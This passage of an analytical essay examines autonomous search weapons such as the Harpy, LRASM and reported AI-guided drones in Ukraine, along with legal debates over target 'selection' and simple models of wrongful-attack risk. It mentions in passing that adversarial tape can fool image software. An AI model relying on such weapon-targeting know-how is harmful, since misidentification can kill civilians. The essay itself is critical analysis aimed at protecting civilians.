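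As of June 2026, one pilot still handled one SkyFall mission at a time. A cautious next step would be to give an operator two or three interceptors, include friendly and civilian aircraft among the simulated targets, and add more interceptors only while the operator keeps rejecting those aircraft as targets.

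## Weapons that search for one class of target

The operator of an interceptor drone picks out one Shahed for it to destroy. With a search weapon, a person chooses only a kind of target, such as enemy air-defence radars, and the weapon finds and attacks an individual one. The person may give this order without anyone knowing where the radars are or whether there are any in the area.

### From activation to attack

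The Harpy is an Israeli drone that dives onto radars and explodes. Before launch, people decide which types of enemy radar are lawful targets and load a library of the signals those radars transmit, which serves as the target profile. They also set the search area and how closely a signal must match the library, and their last decision is to activate the weapon.

The drone flies to the area and circles while its receiver picks up radar signals. An airport's weather radar should match nothing in the library, so the drone keeps circling. When a signal does match, the drone selects the radar that sent it and dives without waiting for approval. If several signals match at once, the weapon also needs a rule for choosing among them. According to the manufacturer's description, which Sari cites, the Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. Enemy crews can therefore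 save a radar by switching it off, but the attacker still achieves much of its aim because the radar no longer detects aircraft.

Designers can build a weapon to fly home, crash in a chosen place or destroy itself in the air if it finds no target. Fragments may hit people below, and a warhead that fails to explode may injure whoever finds it.

An area without real targets is also where a wrong attack is most likely. Suppose a weapon looks for missile launchers among 500 civilian vehicles and attacks the first object that fits its profile. It wrongly matches only one civilian vehicle in 1,000, which is 20 times better than the camera in the earlier example of launchers on a road. If every launcher has left, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is:

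1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

If one launcher is still there and the weapon recognises launchers 95 percent of the time, the chance that it attacks another vehicle by mistake falls to about 22 percent, because it often comes across the launcher first. This assumes that the weapon meets the vehicles in random order and that its errors are independent. No analyst checks the match, so the weapon attacks at the first false one. Old intelligence about whether launchers are present can be as dangerous as a poor sensor.

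### Four designs

The following weapons all search, but they differ in how long they do so and in how much people know about the target beforehand.

| Weapon | Sensor | Target class | Area and time of search | What people control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radio receiver | Radars whose signals are in its library | A preset area, for up to about 2.5 hours | Library, area and moment of launch |
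| Brimstone, self-searching mode | Short-wavelength radar | Armoured vehicles | A preset stretch of ground, for seconds | Where the search starts and ends, and how many missiles to fire |
| LRASM | Radio receiver and infrared camera | A chosen ship within a group | The sea around the ship's expected position, at the end of a long flight | Choice of ship |
| CAPTOR | Underwater microphones | Submarines | The water around its anchor, for months | Where and when to lay it |

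The Harpy is autonomous under the US definition, and hardly anyone disputes this. The American HARM missile also homes on radar signals and recognises radars in much the same way, but its flight is short and a crew normally fires it at a radar they have already found. The Harpy can travel more than 300 miles and search for previously unknown installations, according to a Brookings Institution comparison that Sari cites.

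The British missile Brimstone is harder to classify. It was designed to let an aircraft attack a mass of tanks without aiming at each one. The crew sets the point at which the missile starts to search, so that it passes over friendly troops first, and the missile destroys itself if it finds no armoured vehicle in the area. If the crew has seen a column of eight tanks and fires eight missiles at it, the column is a "specific target group" and the missiles are semi-autonomous. If the crew only suspects that there are tanks somewhere in a valley, the same missiles are autonomous.

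In 2025 the United States told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that the operator of a weapon of this general kind, which locks on after launch, "anticipates" that it will find the intended target. Sari agrees that such weapons don't select targets, but says they start to once their settings let them attack any member of a class within a search area. Whether a weapon counts as selecting targets therefore depends partly on what the crew expected to be there, which outsiders can't observe and the crew may get wrong. Britain's rules for Afghanistan required a person to identify the target, so a later version of Brimstone lets the crew mark it with a laser.

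The LRASM, an American anti-ship missile, is launched at a ship that a person has chosen. It can fly more than 370 km at just under the speed of sound, which takes over 20 minutes, and a ship sailing at 30 knots moves about 20 km in that time. The missile has to find the ship again and tell it apart from escorts and merchant vessels. The Pentagon classes it as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. But the New York Times reported in 2014 that in a test off California the missile had cut contact with its operators and chosen by itself which of three ships to attack. Both descriptions could fit a missile that recognises one preselected ship among three. But if the chosen ship has gone and the missile attacks the one that looks most like it, the missile has selected a new target.

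CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine that the US Navy has since retired, contained a torpedo. It lay anchored in deep water, listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. When it detected a submarine, it released the torpedo, which homed in on the sound. The mine fits the wording of the US definition, but the directive exempts mines from its requirements.

Sari also leaves out mines. He argues that they apply no discriminating criteria and react to whatever sets them off, and he notes that the UN expert group considers an existing treaty protocol sufficient for them. The first reason is convincing for a mine that explodes when a vehicle drives over it, but not for CAPTOR, which distinguished submarines from ships by their sound, much as the Harpy distinguishes one radar from another. The second doesn't apply to CAPTOR either, because that protocol covers mines on land. If searching requires movement,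 CAPTOR did not search, but it made little difference to a submarine crew whether the weapon moved or waited.

### Ground-attack drones in Russia's war against Ukraine

The strongest evidence that a drone has chosen a ground target and killed civilians comes from the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined wreckage concluded that the drone had aimed itself. Operators had sent it to the petrol station, where its software probably picked out the propane tanks, but the drone missed them and hit a wall.

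Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that journalists saw two unexploded drones from earlier attacks, each containing a small commercial Nvidia computer. The drones had no antennas for remote control, though that would also fit a drone flying a preprogrammed route. The computer module was unencrypted, and the Ukrainians found terrain photographs on it and code that, in their experts' view, showed training to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. This is good evidence that Russia is using such drones around the city, but weaker evidence of what this particular drone was aiming at. An analyst at CSIS still prefaced her assessment with "if confirmed".

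If the reconstruction is right, the drone correctly recognised the sort of object it had been trained to find. The worst decision was the human one to make gas tanks at petrol stations a target class. A petrol station can become a military objective if it fuels army vehicles, but the shape of a tank doesn't show who uses the station.

It is less clear how common these drones are. Three days before the strike, the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that Russia had begun to use the autonomous Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to DSnews (July 2026), but this is one official's assessment. Another Russian drone, the V2U, carries the same Nvidia computer. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that the V2U also uses computer vision to navigate, by comparing the ground below with stored photographs. Finding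 the computer in a wreck therefore does not prove that the drone chose its own target.

The main Ukrainian case is a combat trial that became public two years later. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the drone maker Aero Center, said in June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had once launched ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones flew to a set area and attacked whatever their software found, with no video or radio link. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*). Piloted drones sent to check the result found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to 24 Kanal (June 2026).

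Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) reports that nobody has published video of the attack and that Kokhanovskyi, who supplied the technology, was not there. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the attack as unconfirmed. The story is plausible, since Kokhanovskyi was describing a test that his own side never expanded, but he is almost the only source. He says the order limited the drones to an area, not to a class of target, so they could have attacked anyone there, including a medic or a villager who had stayed behind.

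Ukrainian rules still require a person to confirm an attack in its final stage, and an officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told journalists that his unit uses no drones that select and attack targets alone. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in another regiment, was less absolute. UNIAN quotes him as saying that all systems on the battlefield have a human in the loop "to a large extent". A possible exception occurred in June 2025, when Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks. Ukraine says that some of the drones that lost their signal continued along planned routes, and that their warheads armed automatically on detecting a target. People had chosen the bases and the routes, so the software had far less freedom than in the reported "Terminator" test.

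Accounts of other equipment often don't say whether a person or the machine chooses the target. LB.ua (October 2026) reports that a Ukrainian brigade uses Bumblebee drones, which can recognise a target from a database, lock on and attack, with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drone finishes an attack on a target that a pilot marked before the link failed, or that it searches for targets alone. In September the news site Holovne v Ukraini ran a headline saying that drones "themselves find and destroy targets", but the article was about official trials of automatic guidance onto moving ground targets, which six of seven manufacturers passed. Those trials are evidence that the drones can steer onto a moving vehicle, but not that they can be trusted to choose one.

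Some of this software can already recognise people. Weapons of this kind typically learn categories such as "military truck" and "person", according to IBTimes Australia. Ukraine's defence ministry said in August that its neural networks detect both equipment and enemy personnel, but that a human makes the final choice (Glavcom). There is little public evidence that machines have chosen people as targets in combat. Besides the "Terminator" test, writers most often cite Libya in 2020, where a UN panel said Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had a "fire, forget and find" capability. That the drones had this capability does not establish that they picked the people they attacked.

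### The gap between target class and target profile

A weapon can select the wrong target even when its sensor works perfectly, because people define the class by its meaning, such as "enemy tanks", but the target profile describes only a pattern that the sensor can detect. Testing may not reveal the problem, because testers usually count a correctly recognised tank as a success regardless of who is in it.

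A Harpy may correctly identify an enemy radar that is a lawful target but is parked beside a hospital. The explosion may kill patients, and the radar's signal carries no information about nearby buildings. A commander can keep the search area away from known hospitals, but a mobile radar can move. At 50 km/h, it could travel 125 km during the Harpy's two and a half hours of searching, so even a careful check of its surroundings at launch may be out of date by the time of the attack.

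Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, and each has captured some from the other, so a drone trained on the shape of a T-72 can't distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. Painted markings help until mud covers them or a crew repaints them. A radio reply can also identify friendly vehicles, but only if the equipment works, as the Patriot accidents showed.

Once a tank has been knocked out, it no longer contributes to the fighting and no longer belongs to the target class. Attacking it again wastes a weapon and may hit medics or wounded crew climbing out. Designers could make the weapon check for a warm engine as well as the right shape. That would spare many wrecks, but the weapon would also fail to attack a working tank whose crew had switched off the engine to wait in ambush.

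Decoys fit the profile without belonging to the class. Striking an inflatable tank in an empty field only wastes a missile. But an enemy who knows roughly what a weapon searches for can influence where it strikes, and a decoy beside a farmhouse endangers the people inside. Civilians in Zaporizhzhia do the opposite, hanging plastic sheets over gas tanks so that drones won't recognise the shape, according to the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*.

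The gap is widest for people. A soldier who is fighting is a lawful target, but he becomes protected if he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, even though his uniform, body heat and outline stay the same. Raised hands might be a useful cue, but a soldier may also surrender by lying still or by following a drone to the enemy's lines, and someone with raised hands may be throwing a grenade. Civilians near the front may wear army jackets or carry rifles. Software would have to interpret conduct over time to distinguish these cases, but most descriptions of current drones mention only matching an image to a category. The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner, quoted in the Slovenian report, adds that a human pilot can hesitate or change his mind at the last moment.

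Raising the required confidence doesn't establish whether a target may lawfully be attacked. A score of 99 percent for "person" means at best that the object is very probably a person, and doesn't indicate whether he is surrendering. Sari argues that a machine can respect the legal rule on doubt, which protects people and certain objects whose status is unclear, by holding fire whenever its confidence is too low. This works when the doubt is about recognition, for instance whether a blurred shape is a tank or a tractor, but not when the software recognizes the shape with high confidence and doesn't measure legal status at all.

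Sari ranks weapons partly by the size of this gap. The Harpy confirms its target by the hostile radar signal that defines the class, so he considers its final match a direct application of the legal judgement that people made earlier. He contrasts it with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns what a type of target looks like. Appearance is only a proxy for the features that matter in law, so such a bomb is reliable only to the extent that the two coincide. The comparison is sound, but it somewhat overstates how directly the Harpy applies the legal judgement. People labelled the signal hostile when they compiled the library, but it identifies only a model of radar, which other armies may have bought, copied or captured.

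### What it means to "select" a target

Almost every definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the word "select", but writers use it for different steps. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) equates selection with locating and identifying an object. In its example, Iron Dome selects a rocket when its radar detects it, and engages when it determines from speed and direction whether the rocket is a viable target. Britain told the UN expert group in 2018 that Phalanx could detect targets within set limits but could not select them by its own reasoning. Almost any weapon with a seeker selects targets in the encyclopedia's sense, while a machine that only applies preset limits does not select them in Britain's sense.

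Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how armed forces select targets by gradually narrowing a large pool of possible ones, from political approval of broad target sets to positive identification just before an attack. People and machines can both take part. Even an autonomous weapon such as the Harpy does only part of the selecting, because people select the class of target and the drone selects the individual radar.

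His reading matters for the UN group's draft of June 2026, which describes lethal autonomous weapons as able to "identify, select, and engage" a target without human intervention. A weapon must do all three to meet the definition. If "select" means only the final approval, a government could avoid the definition by adding an official who approves every attack without checking it. Sari would therefore drop "identify", read "select" broadly and ask which parts of the job people do. He would keep the draft's exception for attacks in which people determine "the specific target or group of targets". It would still be hard to decide when scattered tanks stop being a group.

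Most of his argument concerns the duty to verify that a target is a military objective. He divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was judged. For the Harpy, people decide before launch that hostile radars of certain types are lawful targets. The drone gathers some of the information, checks how well the signal matches those types, and selects one radar. It therefore does part of what the law requires of the attacker.

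A bomb like the SPICE-250 could take over more of the targeting. Normally, a pilot assigns a target to each bomb, and the manufacturer leaves users to set the rules on whether a bomb that can't find its target may attack something else. Sari imagines a version that searches for both air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and tracks its choice until impact. He warns that if the bomb also adjusted its own criteria for recognising targets, it would begin to change the legal judgement it was supposed to apply.

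Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty at launch, because it concerns the particular object and the weapon hasn't found one yet. He concludes that nobody can assess proportionality at launch either, because nobody can weigh the harm around a radar whose location is unknown. He sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, who makes the assessment, though this takes time. It can make the assessment itself, which he thinks current AI can't do adequately. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects that it might harm civilians, which would rule out many useful attacks.

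This puts Sari at odds with the International Committee of the Red Cross, which also wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The committee holds that only people can make the legal assessments, and that they must make them when the weapon is activated, for every strike that could follow. Sari replies that people can't assess an object the weapon hasn't found, so the committee's position, applied consistently, would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, which the committee doesn't claim. He finds nothing in the treaty that reserves verification to humans. In his view, people must verify targets if they could feasibly do it better than the machine, but a sufficiently reliable machine may do it alone if involving people would destroy the military advantage.

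His point about timing is logical, but it does little to protect civilians from the weapons that armies have now. As Sari describes it, the Harpy uses none of his three options. It attacks without consulting anyone, and a receiver tuned to radar signals can't detect a hospital or a bus. If part of the duty remains after launch, no person or machine can perform it. Only the person who launches the drone can protect civilians, by sending it where no enemy radar is likely to be near them. That requires judging every possible strike in advance, which is roughly what the committee asks for.

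Sari could answer that a forecast about an area does not verify a particular radar, and he insists that the people who plan an attack remain bound by the law whatever they delegate. But the less a weapon can perceive after launch, the more the lawfulness of the attack depends on that forecast. A weapon that broke off its attack when its camera detected an ambulance would provide a real check after launch, though the person launching it would still need to know how often it fails to recognise one.

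## What limits on target, area, time and number achieve

A person who launches a search weapon can't inspect the object it will attack, but can limit its opportunities to attack the wrong one. Forces can narrow the target class, restrict the area, set a time for the weapon to switch off, cap the number of attacks and keep a way to stop it. A joint report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI (2020) groups such measures into controls on the weapon, controls on its surroundings and human supervision. Wood and colleagues think that context and limits on use are usually a far better guide than the system itself to whether a force may use it.

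### Counting the chances of a mistake

A rough model shows what the limits do. Let *D* be the number of non-target vehicles per square kilometre, *A* the area the weapon searches and *p* the chance that it mistakes any one of those vehicles for a target. The expected number of wrongful attacks is:

E = D × A × p

Suppose there are 2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the weapon mistakes 1 in 1,000 for a target. A search area of 25 square km contains 50 vehicles, so the weapon would make an average of 0.05 wrongful attacks per mission, or one every 20 missions. With the same sensor and software, a search area of 500 square km contains 1,000 vehicles, and the average rises to one wrongful attack per mission.

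Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, used the same three quantities to study American search munitions. He points out that the rate of false attacks depends on the target and where the weapon searches for it, and should be much lower for a Scud launcher in the desert than for a command van near a highway intersection. The size of a search area alone is therefore a poor guide to its safety, because 25 square km around a lorry depot can contain more objects that resemble a launcher than 500 square km of sand.

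The model covers a single pass over the area. If the weapon stays, new vehicles drive in. With *F* vehicles entering per hour and a search of *T* hours, it becomes:

E = p × (D × A + F × T)

The table assumes that 100 vehicles enter the small box every hour. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − e^(−E).

| Search | Civilian vehicles met | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of at least one |
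|---|---|---|---|
| 25 sq km, one pass | 50 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 500 sq km, one pass | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 25 sq km, half an hour | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 25 sq km, ten hours | 1,050 | 1.05 | 65% |
| 25 sq km, one pass during an evacuation, with 40 vehicles per sq km | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |

A small area searched for ten hours is slightly more dangerous than one 20 times as large searched once. Limiting the area without also limiting the time therefore reduces the danger much less than it seems to.

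### Which error each limit reduces

A narrow target class mainly reduces *p*. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) compares a weapon triggered by the signature of one type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to set off, with one that targets utility trucks used by soldiers. Civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape.

The choice of class also affects how long a legal judgement stays valid. A warship is a military objective by nature and will probably still be one in an hour, whereas a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops is one only while it carries them. Restricting the class to objects that are military by nature therefore reduces errors that no sensor could detect. But the target profile still does not match the class exactly, so the weapon may attack a wrecked or captured tank.

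Limiting the area reduces the number of non-targets the weapon encounters and lets staff study the ground beforehand. They can look for hospitals in 25 square km much more thoroughly than in 500. Forces may also put up barriers to keep civilians out. The limit gives little protection if the weapon cannot determine its position correctly, for example because an enemy is sending false satellite-navigation signals.

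A limit on how long a weapon stays active restricts both how much can enter the area while it is active and how old the launch decision can become. The ICRC warns that changes on the ground can invalidate the legal judgements made at activation, and that larger areas and longer durations make such changes more likely and larger. A check of a road at noon, for example, is a better guide to what is there at 12:10 than at 22:00.

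A cap on engagements does little to reduce occasional, independent errors. In the 500 square km box, a cap of two wrongful attacks would lower the expected number only from 1 to 0.9, because three or more are unlikely. The cap matters more when errors become frequent. If fog or a software fault raised *p* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the cap would hold wrongful attacks to two, compared with about 50 without it.

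The Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so it can attack only once. In a study for the think tank CNAS, Scharre contrasts it with a hypothetical radar-hunting drone that flies home after its mission. Even with the same sensor and software, that drone could repeat a mistake until it had used all its missiles. But limiting each weapon to one attack doesn't limit the total, since 20 Harpies with the same faulty target library could make 20 wrong attacks. Scharre therefore wants militaries to add up the possible damage from all weapons of one type in operation at the same time. The treaty on cluster munitions also sets a limit on number. According to the ICRC, it exempts a weapon that releases several submunitions only if the weapon has fewer than ten and meets other conditions, including that each submunition can detect and engage a single object.

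The ability to stop a weapon limits how often it repeats an error, but only if somebody notices the error in time. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system can do before a person corrects it. This depends on what the weapon carries, how fast it attacks, how far it reaches and how long the correction takes. A drone with 20 missiles that fires one a minute can make about five wrong attacks if its supervisor needs five minutes to stop it. If it fires one every two seconds, it will have fired all 20 after 40 seconds. A five-minute delay is plausible, since the ceasefire order to USS Gettysburg took almost that long.

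Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* concludes that designers may have to make autonomous systems work at human speed. A compulsory pause after the first attack would be one way to do this. It would give a supervisor time to look at what the weapon had hit, although it would not save the first victim.

Self-deactivation, the oldest of these limits, disables a weapon that nobody can reach. In 1907 states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them. A 1996 protocol requires mines dropped from aircraft or fired by artillery to have both a self-destruct and a self-deactivation mechanism, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). Mines without these mechanisms are legal under the protocol only inside fenced, marked and monitored areas, UNODA explains elsewhere. The backup greatly reduces the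 number of live mines if it fails independently of the self-destruct mechanism. If 1 mine in 10 fails to destroy itself and 1 in 100 of those also fails to deactivate, 1 in 1,000 stays live. If the same damp ruins both mechanisms, the figure could be close to 1 in 10.

Neither mechanism prevents errors while the weapon is active, so the ICRC says that having such a feature is not enough to meet the duty to take precautions.

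### Errors that come together

The model's weakest assumption is that errors are independent and spread evenly. Suppose the weapon recognises every civilian vehicle correctly except one type of milk tanker, which it always mistakes for a launcher. If 1 vehicle in 1,000 is such a tanker, the average error rate is still 1 in 1,000. The weapon makes no mistakes in most small boxes, but in a box that contains a dairy with 20 tankers, it finds 20 false targets where the model predicted 0.05.

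An average error rate can therefore be correct for a whole country and wrong by a factor of 400 for the place where a commander launches the weapon. Only the cap and the ability to stop the weapon still help at the dairy, which is the best reason to have them even when tests suggest that errors are rare.

Correlated errors also reduce the protection gained by having a second weapon check the first. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of non-target, which a munition mistakes for a target 5, 10 and 20 percent of the time, or 10 percent on average. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, the chance that a second will do the same is 14.5 percent, because the object is probably of the kind most often mistaken. This is true even when the munitions have no fault in common. If they share a software fault, the second could repeat the mistake nearly every time.

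Whole groups of machines can fail at once. CNAS recounts how eight American F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the International Date Line. A swarm with a similar flaw in its targeting software would probably make no stray attacks for years and then a great many within hours, rather than the occasional one that the model describes.

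Traffic also depends on the fighting. People flee when an offensive starts, often along the roads that retreating armour uses, so civilian density can rise twentyfold when a commander most wants to launch. A commander who relied on the previous week's count would then calculate the expected number of wrongful attacks as 0.05 when it was 1. A recent drone image of the road would help more than a better estimate of *p*.

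### What testing can show

Everything in the model depends on *p*, which somebody has to measure. The 3/n limit from the discussion of air-defence accidents shows how many trials that takes, and it follows from a short calculation. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent:

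(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small *p* this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, a force therefore needs about 3,000 trials without an error. The confidence describes the test, in that a run of that length without an error would happen only about 5 percent of the time if the true rate were 1 in 1,000.

One error in the series raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials, and two raise it to about 6,300. Larger search areas also require more trials. For a search of 500 square km to be as safe as one of 25 square km, the error rate would have to be 1 in 20,000, and showing that takes 60,000 trials without an error.

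A trial here is an exposure of the weapon's sensor to a non-target under conditions like those in the field. If testers record 30 lorries from 100 angles each, they have 3,000 recordings. But if the errors depend mainly on the type of lorry, they learn little more from these than from 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 10 percent. A weapon that never attacks anything would also pass, so the force must test separately whether the weapon finds real targets.

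Even a very low error rate can be too high when a weapon has many encounters. Scharre imagines officials who are told that a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces and reasonably consider it safe. If it had millions of encounters, as Patriot did in 2003, it could make hundreds of such attacks in one campaign.

People inside an organisation may also disagree about a rare risk by a factor of 1,000. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Feynman found that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before the accident. By the rule above, that record could rule out only a risk higher than about 1 in 8, so neither group could have based its figure on the record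 alone. A commander who receives an error rate for a weapon should ask how many trials it is based on and who ran them.

A narrow target class makes testing more manageable because fewer conditions can affect whether the weapon identifies a target correctly. Testers of a weapon that attacks vehicles by their appearance might have to consider 20 kinds of civilian vehicle, five kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night. That makes 600 combinations, and running 3,000 trials of each would take 1.8 million trials. Terrain and daylight matter much less for a weapon that homes in on one type of radar, so testers mainly need to know which other transmitters in the region send similar signals.

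Limits on area and time also reduce the range of conditions in which a weapon must be tested. A force that will use the weapon only in one desert, in daylight and for 20 minutes can test it in just those conditions. The results hold only within those limits, so a commander who moves the weapon to a town is using it untested, even if it has worked well in the desert.

Simulation can supply millions of trials, but only of conditions that somebody thought to include. For example, the F-22's testers had not discovered what crossing the International Date Line would do to the aircraft's software, even though the line was well known.

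A software update makes a weapon's performance uncertain again, because earlier trials tested the old program. The ICRC holds that states must repeat their legal review whenever a change, including one produced by machine learning, affects how a weapon selects or engages targets. That is hard to do at the pace of the current war in Ukraine, where at least one manufacturer can update its interceptors remotely. Testers can run a new version on stored recordings within hours, which would catch many faults, but not those that appear only with vehicles or weather missing from the recordings. When Maven's image software proved of little use in Ukraine, developers had to collect new satellite images of the country before retraining it, according to ARI.

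The 3/n rule holds only if the test cases resemble the cases the weapon will meet, and an adaptive enemy has good reason to make them differ. ARI mentions experiments in which strips of tape on a stop sign made image software read it as a speed limit. A random sample of 3,000 might never include such a sign, but an enemy needs to find only one trick that works and can then use it everywhere. A clean test record is therefore much better evidence of how the weapon will treat civilian traffic than of how it will treat an enemy trying to fool it. Even this distinction can fail if the enemy disguises its vehicles as civilian ones, because developers then have a reason to widen the target profile.

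### What the limits cost

The most obvious drawback is missed targets. At 50 km/h, a launcher spotted three minutes ago is within a circle of about 20 square km, so a small search area is enough. After 20 minutes, the circle covers about 870 square km. With the traffic and error rate of the first example, searching all of it would lead to an expected 1.7 wrongful attacks. A limit of 25 square km protects civilians, but unless the force can get fresher intelligence, it will probably lose the launcher, which may fire again that evening.

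Tight limits reduce military effectiveness less than they seem to, however, because a single-use munition that attacks a milk tanker can no longer attack the launcher. Jacques reports that earlier analyses had found the rate of false attacks to be the most important single factor in the success of search munitions. Commanders therefore have their own reason to want small search areas and narrow target classes. Their interests diverge from those of civilians when missiles are cheap and plentiful, or when there are few false targets. Jacques also simulated a rule requiring a second munition to confirm each target. The rule usually improved the results, but it made them slightly worse where false attacks were already rare and the warhead was powerful, because the second munition sometimes failed to recognise a real target.

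Limits are also rigid. If a drone is limited to two attacks and finds eight tanks advancing on a village, it will stop after the second attack, where a person could ask for permission to continue. Nor can it leave its assigned area to follow a launcher, even if the road beyond is empty. Supervision restores some flexibility, but many of these weapons are meant for places where the radio link doesn't work, so nobody can correct an error. ARI calls the ability to operate without a link the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a machine that needs a link goes inert when it loses it.

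A limit on activation time can also lead to deaths, as it did on USS Stark, whose Phalanx gun was on standby when missiles hit the ship.

The ICRC wants users to be able to understand, predict and explain what a weapon will do, and commanders need this to judge an attack in advance. But CNAS warns that enemies can exploit predictable behaviour to make a system act as they wish. An opponent who knows that a weapon attacks only one class of target, or stops after a certain number of attacks, can plan accordingly. Commanders can reduce this problem by varying the areas and times and keeping them secret from the enemy, as long as the person who launches the weapon knows them. The target class is harder to hide, because wrecks reveal what the weapon attacks.

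NDU Press (2017) warned that American forces might face adversaries willing to use fully autonomous weapons without the restrictions the United States accepts. How much this matters depends on the task. In missile defence, a side that waits ten seconds for human approval can lose the chance to fire a second interceptor. In a search for launchers, an enemy that lets its weapons search larger areas will find more launchers, but it will also waste more weapons on lorries. The unrestricted side gains most where speed decides the outcome, and in those cases defensive systems already have the most freedom.

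### Whether limits hold in war

The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC fears these restraints are weakening. Peter Maurer, then its president, said in 2021 that interest was growing in weapons that attack "a wider range of targets, over greater areas and longer durations" (Defense One, 2021). An earlier version of the position paper, ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), lists use against more types of target and in more situations among current trends, with offensive loitering munitions as an example.

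The ICRC, which campaigns for a treaty, mainly describes a trend in military interest and investment. That trend is good evidence of where the technology is heading but weaker evidence that forces relax limits on weapons they already have. There are few documented cases of forces changing such limits, and they include both relaxing and tightening them.

Patriot is the clearest case of limits loosening under pressure. Its crews were discouraged from using the automatic mode, but they turned to it once Scuds were arriving in 1991. Limits can also tighten. The rules for Patriot became stricter after the accidents of 2003, Phalanx may engage fewer kinds of target on land than at sea, and Britain's rules for Afghanistan led to a version of Brimstone with more human control.

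Two recent cases are more worrying. Lavender's cut-off score reportedly moved during the war in Gaza. Lowering the cut-off adds people to the list of potential targets without any new evidence against them, and someone could change the threshold in a weapon just as quietly. The Russian drone that was apparently trained to attack propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia shows how broad a target class can be in wartime, though no public record shows that Russia widened it from a narrower one.

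Such cases suggest that the form of a limit affects whether it lasts. A commander under pressure can change a numerical setting within seconds, but it takes much longer to give a single-use drone a second warhead or adapt a radio receiver to recognise lorries. Physical limits are therefore more dependable than settings, though less flexible. Where a force has to rely on settings, it could require a second officer to approve any loosening and make the change expire after a day. Neither measure would prevent a commander from loosening a limit in an emergency, but the expiry would make the change less likely to become permanent.

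Mines show the risk of relying on limits alone. According to the ICRC, armies used them with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, with unacceptable consequences for civilians. States restricted mines in 1980 and added requirements for fencing, monitoring and time limits in 1996. A year later, a large majority of states decided that these limits were not enough for mines triggered by people and banned them, while mines that attack vehicles remained legal. This history supports treating the target class as more important than limits on area or time, although a mine triggered by a footstep has a much cruder target profile than a Harpy.

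Supporters of limited autonomy reply that refusing it can also lead to deaths. They are right about missile defence, where people may not be able to approve every shot in time. A navy that gave up automatic modes would lose sailors while protecting few civilians at sea.

The argument is less convincing for weapons that search for targets on land. A Harpy can spare pilots from flying towards an air-defence radar, and attacking one radar is less dangerous to people nearby than a rocket barrage across the whole valley, but piloted attacks and barrages are not the only alternatives. Scharre considers the value of unsupervised offensive weapons much less clear, because capable militaries can often keep a short-range link that resists jamming and let somebody in a nearby vehicle approve each attack. In the ICRC's reading, the law may require a force to choose such an option if it is feasible and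 would reduce harm to civilians. Feasibility depends on the jamming at the time, and a state fighting for its survival is likely to interpret "feasible" more narrowly than other states.

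## Rules that permit limited autonomy and where they draw the line

Even Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, does not want to ban every weapon that selects its own targets. It would prohibit those that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and restrict the others, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The argument is mostly about where to draw the line. US policy sorts weapons by how people operate them and what job they do. A text that UN experts adopted in September 2026 bases the distinction on human control and on whether people can foresee and limit a weapon's effects. The Red Cross would also consider what the weapon attacks.

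### US Directive 3000.09

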